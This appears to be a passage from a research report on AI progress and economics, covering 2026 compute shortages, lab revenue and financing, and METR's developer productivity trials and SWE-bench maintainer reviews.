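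The shortage continued into the autumn. In July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that it would last for the foreseeable future and said the company faced hard choices about which models to train and which products to expand (中财网, *OpenAI总裁预测AI算力短缺将长期持续*, 2026). Executives raising money for data centres have an incentive to predict shortages. In September Albergotti's *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (2026) linked OpenAI's new prices to the cost of running always-on assistants. In October *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that Anthropic was still struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

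A November survey by Futurum, which the analyst Nick Patience cites, asked companies whether limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. Among those using Claude, 62% said yes, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. These figures probably overstate the shortage of computing capacity, because the limits include plan allowances, which customers can often raise by paying more.

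Some usage limits may have had little to do with a shortage of chips. Beck points out in *Starving Genies* that Google and Amazon make their own chips and Anthropic has a preferential supply agreement, yet all three cut limits at the same time. But Google's own chips didn't give it enough capacity, and 中财网 reports that it was renting computers from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Beck's doubts apply better to changes that look like pricing decisions, such as when some users found in April that Claude Code had disappeared from the $20 plan. Anthropic described this as a limited test.

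Anthropic also withheld its Mythos model that month, but Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) attributes this to worries about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, not to a shortage of computing capacity. Withholding a model still affects the comparison between benchmarks and revenue, because METR can measure the model's time horizon even though customers can't buy it and it earns almost nothing.

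### What a capacity limit does to growth

A lab that sells everything it can serve has revenue of

R = N × u × s × v

where N is its computing capacity, u is the fraction in use, s is the share of that use which goes to customers instead of research, and v is the revenue from each unit sold. If u, s and v stay the same, revenue grows exactly as fast as capacity, so it follows the construction of data centres, however quickly the models improve. New capacity takes 18 to 24 months to arrive, by longyield's estimate, which is much longer than the gap between model releases.

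A lab can also serve more customers from its existing data centres. 22V Research (2026) assumes that Anthropic has an average of 2 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, uses 60% of it and sells half of the used capacity to customers, so 0.6 gigawatts would generate revenue. Raising the customers' share from half to three quarters would increase revenue by 50% without new chips, but would leave less capacity for research.

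Suppose a lab sells 100 units of computing at $1 each and just meets demand. A year later customers would buy 600 units at that price, but the lab can serve only 300. It can keep the price at $1 and ration use, or raise the price until customers want only 300 units. With a constant price elasticity of demand, ε, the price p that achieves this satisfies

600 × p^(−ε) = 300, so p = 2^(1/ε)

| Response | Price | Revenue growth | Doubling time |
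|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limits, same price | $1.00 | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Price rise, ε = 2 | $1.41 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Price rise, ε = 1 | $2.00 | 6× | 4.6 months |
| Price rise, ε = 0.5 | $4.00 | 12× | 3.3 months |

With usage limits, revenue triples while demand grows sixfold. If companies raise prices instead, revenue grows as fast as demand only if the price elasticity of demand (ε) is exactly 1, and faster if customers are less sensitive to price. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* said that AI companies currently prefer limits to price rises, so revenue has probably understated demand during shortages.

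The error reverses when the new data centres open. If the lab in the example doubles its capacity the following year while demand stays at 600 units, revenue at the original price doubles from $300 to $600. A shortage can therefore delay a surge in revenue until a time when neither the models nor customer demand has changed, which makes it harder to match changes in revenue growth with changes in benchmark scores.

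Anthropic's accounts suggest that most of its growth did not depend on adding chips. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, 135% more than a year earlier. Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period. Revenue per dollar spent on serving customers therefore rose sixfold, from about $1.14 in the first half of 2025 to $6.80 a year later. Computing also got cheaper, so the capacity serving customers probably grew by more than 135%, but it is unlikely to have grown enough to explain the rise in revenue.

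Most of the growth therefore came from earning more from each unit of computing. Better models would have this effect if customers paid more for the models' work, but so would more efficient software, higher prices, fewer discounts and moving chips from free users to paying ones. The accounts don't separate these causes, and only better models would be evidence for the benchmark rates.

### How investors' money reaches AI spending

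Suppliers sometimes invest in the companies that buy from them. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic before April 2026, when it invested another $5 billion and agreed to add up to $20 billion later. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026). Amazon buys shares, Anthropic can use the cash to rent Amazon's computers, and Amazon books the rent as revenue. Even the full $33 billion would cover less than a third of Anthropic's commitment, so Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors.

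When Anthropic spends Amazon's investment on renting Amazon's computers, the spending inflates Amazon's revenue, not Anthropic's. Cordle objects in *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap* that much of Anthropic's revenue also passes through cloud companies, which sell Claude, rent computers to Anthropic and own shares in it. But if a bank buys Claude through Amazon, the money comes from the bank. The sale would be circular only if Amazon bought Claude for itself with the investment in mind. The investment does help sales indirectly, because it pays for capacity and lets Anthropic charge less than it otherwise could.

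Suppliers also guarantee some of the debt that funds Anthropic's computing capacity. Epoch AI describes about $35 billion of borrowing to buy Google's AI chips for Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom has promised conditional support for much of that debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gives similar backing to $15.2 billion of loans for the data centres. These guarantees don't add to Anthropic's revenue today, but they mean a fall in its revenue would also hurt its suppliers.

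Startups that buy tokens with venture capital can raise a model developer's revenue above what the final users would support. If a startup spends $150 on tokens for every $100 it collects from its users, investors fund at least a third of its token bill. The developer's accounts still look healthy because the startup pays in full. Anthropic counts its customers by how much they spend, which doesn't show how many of them depend on venture capital.

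Labs may also sell subscriptions below cost. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes AI use as still partly subsidized. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses $60 worth of computing, the lab records as revenue only the $20 that the subscriber chose to pay. The subsidy therefore inflates token counts more than revenue. At $60 a month, many would leave, but revenue would fall only if more than two thirds of subscribers did.

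### How much of the revenue could be artificial

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, shows whether a company is selling below cost. Kahn's figures imply a margin of about 85% for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, up from 12% a year earlier. If the cost figure leaves out the cloud partners' cut, the 2026 margin would be closer to 77%. Either way, customers on average paid far more than it cost to serve them.

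An average can hide unprofitable subscriptions, but even if every subscription lost money and every subscriber left when prices rose, Anthropic would keep most of its revenue. Enterprise customers who pay by usage supplied $13.1 billion, or 80%, of its first-half revenue.

Critics could reply that research is also a cost of keeping customers, because customers switch when a rival has a better model. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in those six months. Adding the $2.4 billion for serving customers brings the total to $12.1 billion. Revenue still covered this, at about $1.35 for each dollar of computing, but by a much smaller margin than when only the computing for serving customers is counted. Kahn reports that Anthropic claims more than two dollars, presumably using a different period or definition.

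Cash flow shows whether a lab depends on new investment to pay its bills. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's first-half cash flow at +$3.9 billion. If that is cash from operations, customers were paying for all of the company's running costs. Its net loss of $80.7 billion in the same period is misleading, because it came mainly from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose in value. The operating loss was only $693 million.

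Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo reports that the third-quarter costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The costs also included $5.0 billion for computing rented at short notice, which is much more expensive than capacity under long contracts. Some of this computing may have been used for training, but paying so much extra suggests that Anthropic was short of chips more than customers.

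OpenAI depends far more on investors. Forlini cites a forecast that it will burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, nearly as much as its annual run rate. In *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, Stan (2026) reports that a July presentation to investors projected $856 billion of spending on computing, up from $600 billion in February, and $278 billion of cash burn. The cash also pays for training and future capacity, so these figures don't show that OpenAI sells below cost. Gross margin would be a better test, but OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts.

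Margins and cash flow can't detect customers who are spending their own investors' money. Data on customers could, but Anthropic's published figures are too broad. About 250 customers spent at least $10 million over the year to September, another 1,650 at least $1 million, and another 10,000 at least $100,000. If each spent only the minimum for its group, the total would be

250 × $10M + 1,650 × $1M + 10,000 × $0.1M ≈ $5.2 billion

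Anthropic's revenue over that year was about $35 billion. The counts therefore show the source of only 15% of it, and a few very large customers could account for much of the rest.

Retention is slightly more helpful. Customers from a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold, which is unlikely if most of them had only been trying Claude out. But a startup may also increase its spending that much after raising more money. The figure would be a much better test if Anthropic reported it separately for profitable companies and for startups that depend on venture capital.

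Even a large share of artificial demand would change the growth rate relatively little. Suppose investors had funded half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 and none of it a year earlier. The remaining revenue would still have grown sevenfold, doubling every 4.3 months instead of every 3.2. Artificial demand therefore casts more doubt on the level of revenue and how long it will last than on the finding that it grew very fast.

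### Long commitments and customers who can leave

Anthropic has signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, EconoTimes reports. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, which is slightly more than the company's annualized third-quarter revenue and 87% of its October run rate. Another $381 billion falls due by the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. Revenue would have to be about 45% above October's run rate to cover those payments alone. That increase is modest for a company that grew 12-fold in a year, but Anthropic would have to sustain the higher revenue for years. Nearly all of the remaining $449 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045.

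Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Its customers have committed to spending much less. Kahn reports that in June they had signed contracts for $10.8 billion of future services, equal to two months' revenue at July's run rate. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to companies that agree to minimum spending over several years. The size of customer contracts relative to revenue will therefore show how confident customers are that they will still want Claude.

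Some of the computing may not arrive. Patience notes that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline, and that up to $44.6 billion with another supplier, Nscale, depends on financing that nobody has found yet. Together these make up about 9% of the commitments. If the capacity never arrives, Anthropic will owe less but also have less to sell. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* explains that late data centres force a lab to limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive computing elsewhere.

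In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England warned that the financing of AI was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that stress in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others. The Bank estimated that AI-related bond sales by the largest cloud companies would more than double to over $305 billion in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank put those companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, and said they could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

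The Bank was warning about what would happen if revenue disappointed, and did not say that today's revenue is artificial. The links it describes also matter for measuring AI progress, because AI revenue could fall sharply while the models kept improving. If investors became more cautious, startups might cut their token spending at the same time as suppliers stopped funding new capacity.

### A financing bubble or a shortage

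AI revenue in 2026 may have understated demand because customers wanted more than the labs could supply. Another interpretation is that cheap capital produced sales that would disappear without it. Axios reported in June that companies were getting "sticker shock" from their AI bills, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

There is good evidence that Anthropic was short of computing capacity, because it paid extra for chips and earned high margins on what it sold. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI. Its revenue stalled in the autumn partly because GPT-6.2 was poorly received, which suggests weak demand for the model rather than a shortage of capacity.

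Both readings can also be true of the same company. A long queue at a shop that sells below cost is weak evidence of how many people would pay full price. Many of the limits that Anthropic loosened after renting Colossus 1 applied to subscriptions, the part of its business where prices are most likely to be below cost. Limits on customers who pay by the token are better evidence of unmet demand, because those customers seem to pay well above the cost of serving them.

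The opening of new data centres will help test whether limited capacity has been holding back revenue. If it has, revenue should rise soon after each site opens, without price cuts. If demand is weaker than it looked, chips will sit idle or prices will fall. New models may arrive at the same time, so the labs should compare customers who had been hitting their usage limits with those who hadn't. Extra capacity should raise spending mainly in the first group, while a better model should raise it in both.

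Testing for investor-funded demand requires data on who the customers are. Companies that handle business expenses could compare AI spending by profitable firms with spending by startups, before and after venture funding falls. If only the startups cut back, the size of their cut would give a rough estimate of how much AI revenue had depended on investors.

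## The 2025 trial in which experienced developers were slowed down

Customers can pay for AI that saves them no time, and neither revenue nor token counts would show this. METR's early-2025 trial timed experienced programmers at work, so it could measure whether AI saved them time, and it found that AI slowed them down.

That result applies only to the tools of early 2025. Most of the work took place in February and March of that year, before Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. METR (2026) wrote in February 2026 that AI was probably speeding developers up more by then, although its follow-up trial gave only weak evidence of how much. The early trial is still useful for judging benchmarks, because coding scores were already high in the same months and METR later investigated why developers were slowed down despite those scores.

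### Real tasks and a coin flip

The 16 participants regularly contributed to large open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. On average, a project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developer had made 1,500 changes to it over five years. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

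Becker and colleagues asked each developer for a list of bugs, features and other work they wanted to do. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool, or none. Otherwise they could use search engines but not generative AI. METR paid them $150 an hour, offered them the code editor Cursor and showed them how to use its AI agent. They mostly ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

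The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average. The time for each task included any corrections made after another programmer reviewed the work, so a developer couldn't look faster by submitting sloppy code.

The trial measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. In a sample of screen recordings, developers didn't prompt an AI model in about 16% of the tasks where AI was allowed. If allowing AI didn't change how long those tasks took, then AI slowed the other tasks by a little more than the average slowdown across all the tasks where it was allowed.

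### From task times to 19%

In the raw averages, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer. Part of that was bad luck, because the coin flips happened to give the AI group slightly harder tasks. The developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

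where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The coefficient β therefore compares tasks that the developers expected to be equally long. The forecasts came before the coin flips, so the assignment can't have influenced them.

The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. A 19% increase means β is about 0.174, and the published confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.079:

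e^(0.174 ± 1.96 × 0.079) − 1 = +2% to +39%

The confidence interval barely excludes zero, and it became somewhat wider when the researchers resampled the developers as well as their tasks. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against a large speedup than for a slowdown of any particular size.

Other checks changed the estimate very little. Developers reported their own hours, but on the tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on recording length and 24% based on reported hours. When the study ended, 27 tasks had not been reviewed, so the researchers had to estimate the time for later corrections. Even extreme assumptions about that time kept the slowdown between 14% and 23%.

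### The gap between perceived and measured speed

Nobody had expected a slowdown. Becker and colleagues also collected forecasts from 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts, who knew the study's design and how much experience the developers had with AI tools.

| Estimate | Change in task time | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
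| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

After finishing the work, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Tasks with AI actually took about 50% longer than they thought. METR (2025) considered the finding that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" more robust than the slowdown itself. The data support that view, because if the true effect were at the bottom of the confidence interval, the slowdown would almost vanish, but the developers would still have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

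The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated well with the actual times, at about 0.6 both with and without AI. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving got smaller. They could tell which tasks suited AI, but they greatly overestimated how much it helped overall. A survey that asks programmers where AI helps most is therefore more reliable than one that asks how much faster it makes them.

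One reason for the misjudgement may be that AI made the work easier without making it quicker. Some developers said tasks felt like less effort with AI, though another noticed no difference. After the study ended, 69% kept using Cursor. Subscription renewals are poor evidence of time saved, because people may well keep paying for a tool that makes work more pleasant.

### What slowed the developers down

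Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. Much of the evidence comes from interviews and from comparisons between small groups of tasks, and they warn against relying on any single piece of it.

Developers' familiarity with the code is one of the explanations for the slowdown best supported by the data. For the later half of the tasks, developers rated beforehand how much experience they had with that kind of work. AI slowed them more on familiar tasks and on tasks they could do from memory. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at points such as saving a change, thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another, who maintained a specialized part of a project, saw no way for an AI agent to do better than they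 could there.

The evidence on project size is weaker. It comes from developers' comments and a comparison with other groups' trials, which found speedups on small new projects. One developer reported that AI had made strange changes elsewhere in the code, which took time to find and remove. Large, old projects also depend on unwritten knowledge. A line that looks useless may have to stay because older software relies on it, and a model can't detect that from the code alone.

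High quality standards increased the time lost to unreliable suggestions. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of them read every line of AI code they used, all of them had to modify some of it, and 56% often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then threw the result away and wrote the code by hand.

In the screen recordings, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they could use AI. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it, which together would be about 15 minutes on a task that grew from 100 to 119 minutes. They also spent time writing prompts, and somewhat more time idle. Because the total time went up, these activities together must have added more time than developers saved on coding and searching.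 Waiting alone was too brief to explain much of the slowdown. The recordings overrepresent short tasks, so the split on longer work may differ.

The developers could have avoided all of this lost time by switching the AI off. They probably kept using it because they were overconfident about how much it helped. Someone who believes a tool saves them 20% of their time will keep using it even on tasks where it slows them down.

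It is less clear whether developers took longer because they did more work with AI. When they could use it, they wrote 47% more code for each hour a task was forecast to take, but this could easily be chance. Those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if extra work explained the slowdown. Cheating was too rare to matter, since developers used AI in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks that forbade it.

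### The main criticisms

Recht (2025), a computer scientist, thinks the error bars are "made up" and objects that the trial had no control group, because all 16 people worked both with AI and without it. But tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so the tasks without AI serve as the control group, and comparing developers with themselves removes differences in skill. Still, a small group that METR didn't choose at random can't represent programmers in general, and one person's tasks can affect one another. Developers chose the order of their tasks after the random assignment. If they tended to do the ones without AI while they were fresh, AI would look slower than it was. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but couldn't rule it out.

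The most popular criticism is that the developers hadn't learned to use the tool. Willison points out that 56% of them had never used Cursor, and suspects that AI coding has a much steeper learning curve than people expect. The only participant who seemed to have more than 50 hours of practice was Quentin Anthony, who had a 38% speedup, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*

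Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead researchers, replied that earlier trials had found speedups among people with no more experience using AI tools. Nearly all the developers had used AI chatbots before, and outside reviewers had considered prompting the main skill. Practice could also inflate the measured speedup if heavy users get worse at programming without AI, even though the AI is no better.

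The data give the learning-curve theory little support. Excluding up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI barely changed the slowdown, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor. After the paper came out, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. Adding their tasks cut the estimated speedup after 50 hours of practice from about 25% to about zero. Two developers are too few to settle the question, and Rush accepts that some skills may appear only after hundreds of hours. Anthony suggests instead that programmers treat AI as a "magic bullet" and keep trying it on problems it is unlikely to solve.

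Becker and colleagues agree that the setting was unusual. They say their findings are consistent with large speedups on new projects or in unfamiliar code. They had asked developers to break long jobs into pieces of two hours or less, so the tasks were shorter than usual. People who relied heavily on AI may also have declined to take part. Developers were paid by the hour and so had no financial reason to hurry, but this was equally true with and without AI. A bonus for each finished task would have encouraged them to split up their work or lower their standards.

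### Code that passes the tests

While the trial was running, the best models could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help. This benchmark consists of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An AI's proposed code change counts as a success if it passes automated tests, but the maintainers who decide what goes into a project's code expect more than that.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, they judged none fit to merge into the project without changes. All four passing patches had inadequate tests of their own, and most also had missing documentation or formatting faults. The sample is tiny and both projects have strict standards, but the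 results match what the developers in the trial had said about cleaning up AI code.

In March 2026 METR (2026) published a larger comparison. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. Because such judgements vary, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

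Some patches were rejected only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the original problem, despite passing the tests. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. But the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which made the AI patches look better.

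METR also converted both standards into time horizons, using estimates of how long each SWE-bench issue takes a person.

| Model | Time horizon judged by tests | Time horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

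The gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgement is large, and METR considers it solid. The evidence that usefulness improved more slowly than scores is weaker. From the first model to the last, the time horizon grew about twelvefold by the tests and fourfold by the maintainers' judgement, but the issues in SWE-bench cover too narrow a range of lengths for a reliable trend, and METR says the difference in doubling times is too uncertain to take seriously. In a simpler comparison of acceptance rates, progress was also slower by the maintainers' judgement, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points and lost statistical significance when METR kept only the models that had led the field.

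SWE-bench has other faults too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns of growing contamination, which inflates scores because models have seen the problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI also notes that tests from real projects can be too strict, which lowers scores, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. In METR's small check, this affected only one of 27 issues, so it does little to close the gap with the maintainers' judgement.

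### Why the scores and the trial disagreed

Benchmarks may overstate how useful AI was, the trial may understate it, or the two may measure different work.

The maintainers' reviews are strong evidence that test scores overstate usefulness, and METR says they make the slowdown "slightly less surprising", but they don't fully explain it. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring the agent's patches from the trial's projects up to standard. The original maintainers had needed about 78 minutes to do the tasks from scratch. If those estimates are right, even flawed patches should have saved a lot of time. But METR calls them very rough, and its staff made them with the finished human solution in front of them. A developer without that solution first has to write the prompt, wait, read the patch and work out what is wrong with it. Poor patches explain why AI helped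 less than its scores suggested, but the slowdown also depends on the time these steps take and on developers underestimating it.

The trial may have understated AI's usefulness to these developers a little, but it probably didn't miss a large speedup. For a true time saving of 24% to show up as a 19% slowdown, the study's flaws would have had to make the tasks with AI look 57% longer than they were (1.19 / 0.76 = 1.57). None of the checks moved the estimate by nearly that much. A far smaller error could have made no effect look like a slowdown, however, because the interval for the slowdown starts at 2%.

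Benchmarks and the trial also compare different things. As AI Engineer notes in its summary of a 2025 conference talk, METR's time horizons compare an AI working alone with a person working alone, so they don't measure how fast a person works with AI. Epoch AI raises a similar puzzle about office work. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people kept writing them when the best AI could already do roughly hour-long tasks half the time.

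The trial's tasks do not seem to have been unusually hard for AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 38% success rate on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is close to what METR's benchmark would predict for a model with a time horizon of about an hour. The trial differed from the benchmark in the standard the finished work had to meet and in its human baseline, which was developers who already knew the code well.

The break-even rule for coding agents shows how much this can matter. Suppose instructing and checking an agent takes 15 minutes. To save time on average, the agent has to succeed more than 25% of the time for a newcomer who needs an hour to do the task by hand, and more than 75% of the time for a maintainer who needs 20 minutes. The maintainer's stricter standards also lower the success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time would save the newcomer an average of 15 minutes per task but slow the maintainer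 down by 5.

In this example, the success rate could rise from 25% to 75% without saving the maintainer any time, although the newcomer would benefit at every rate in that range. Speedups for experts would then lag behind benchmark scores.

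## The 2025–26 follow-up trial and the surveys beside it

In August 2025 METR began a second trial to see how AI's effect on programmers was changing. The first trial, which used tools that were soon out of date, had found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The new results point towards a speedup, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls them an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

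### What the second trial found

Ten developers from the first trial took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of open-source projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As before, they described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed factor |
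|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speedup. The evidence that something changed between the trials is stronger. On the logarithmic scale METR uses, the gap between +19% and −18% is about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The estimates aren't fully independent, because ten of the original 16 participants contributed to both.

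The small effect among new developers is odd because some of them worked on smaller and newer projects, where the first trial's findings suggested that AI should help more. The intervals overlap so much that this may be due to chance, but the new developers may also have kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) pooled both groups in METR's public data and found that AI cut task time by 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD tried several thresholds and chose one that gave a large difference, so the difference is probably exaggerated. Still, developers in the first trial could also tell roughly which tasks suited AI.

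### Why METR distrusts the result

The first problem was recruitment, because participants had to accept that AI would be randomly disallowed on about half of their tasks. A growing share of developers told METR that they did not want to work that way, even when they could pick the tasks and earn $50 an hour. The developers most optimistic about AI were therefore the most likely to stay out. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason, though the lower pay probably contributed. Pay and tools both changed between the trials, so the data can't separate their effects.

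Developers who joined could still hold tasks back, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had done so because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Neither problem makes the comparison unfair for the submitted tasks, because chance still decided which of them allowed AI, but the result describes the wrong tasks and people. Unfinished tasks are a bigger problem. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of the tasks in that group. Suppose a developer forecasts two hours for each of several tasks, but without AI half take one hour and half take three. AI would cut each task's time by 20%, lowering the average from 120 minutes to 96. If the developer gives up on half of the three-hour tasks when AI is forbidden, the finished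 ones average 100 minutes, and the measured saving shrinks from 20% to 4%. METR's adjustment for forecasts can't correct this because the forecasts were identical.

Recording time also became harder, because a developer who starts an agent on one task often works on another while waiting. Someone who runs two agents for an hour and logs the full hour against each has recorded two hours for one hour of work, which hides the benefit of working in parallel. Logging only the minutes spent typing would overstate that benefit. Some developers also said the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, so the recorded times were not always for equivalent work.

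METR concluded that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup for these developers. It also believed, based partly on conversations with developers, that AI was helping them more by early 2026.

### How missing tasks shrink the estimate

An invented example shows how large the error from held-back tasks can be. A developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by only 5% on seven of them and to 30 minutes each on the other three.

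| High-gain tasks held back | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 14.8 | −26% |
| One | 18 | 14.3 | −21% |
| Two | 16 | 13.8 | −14% |
| All three | 14 | 13.3 | −5% |

In this example, holding back three tasks out of ten hides four fifths of the saving, which weakens METR's argument that the bias is limited because selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

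TFD applied a rough correction to the real data, assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the sample. This raised the estimated time saving from 6% to about 20%, or a speed factor of 1.25. These assumptions deliberately favour high speedups, but the true figure could be higher, because the task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without has a much larger gain than any in that calculation.

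The bias also grows as AI improves. If a better model turns two more of the ten tasks into 30-minute jobs, the true saving rises from 26% to 40%. But if the developer also holds those tasks back from the trial, the measured saving stays at 5%. Results from a series of such trials could therefore stay flat while the benefit of AI grew quickly, so flat results would not be good evidence against the benchmark rates.

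Other researchers face similar difficulties. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies in fields such as biosecurity, education and software. AI is now part of so much everyday work that researchers struggle to define a realistic control group or to stop its members using AI. A model may also change during the study. Paskov and colleagues judge that the usual remedies for control-group problems don't work well enough here. Their suggestions include fixed versions of each model and agreed conventions for what a control group may use.

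### What workers report

A survey doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much they gained from AI. Half of them regularly used Claude Code.

METR asked workers about speed and value separately. For speed, it asked how long their current tasks would have taken without AI. For value, it asked three questions, including how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI and how many copies of the worker, without AI, the team would need as a replacement. The median answer was 3× for speed and between 1.4× and 2× for value, depending on the question.

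The respondents also put their gain in value at 1.3× in March 2025 and 2× in March 2026, and forecast 2.5× for March 2027. These answers imply growth of 54% in the first year and 25% in the second, so the respondents expected growth to slow. However, the 2025 figure comes from memory and the 2027 figure is a guess.

The answers are probably too high. The 1.3× recalled for early 2025 is close to the speedup of about 1.25× that developers in the first trial believed they were getting at the time, when the true factor was 0.84. If the survey's respondents overstated their gains in the same proportion, 2× would really be about 1.3×, though nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same.

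METR checked the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. Two of them had published the work they did with AI, and METR was confident that both had overstated its value. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed in the first trial, reported lower gains than any other group. They may have been more accurate or may have overcorrected.

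The sample is also unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views or heavy AI use may have been more willing to finish a long survey. The survey is better evidence that technical workers thought their gains had grown than of how large those gains were.

### What the transcripts record

Coding agents keep a record of their work, so researchers can estimate time savings without asking people to remember them. METR examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI model read a summary of each one and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. METR then calculated

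time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

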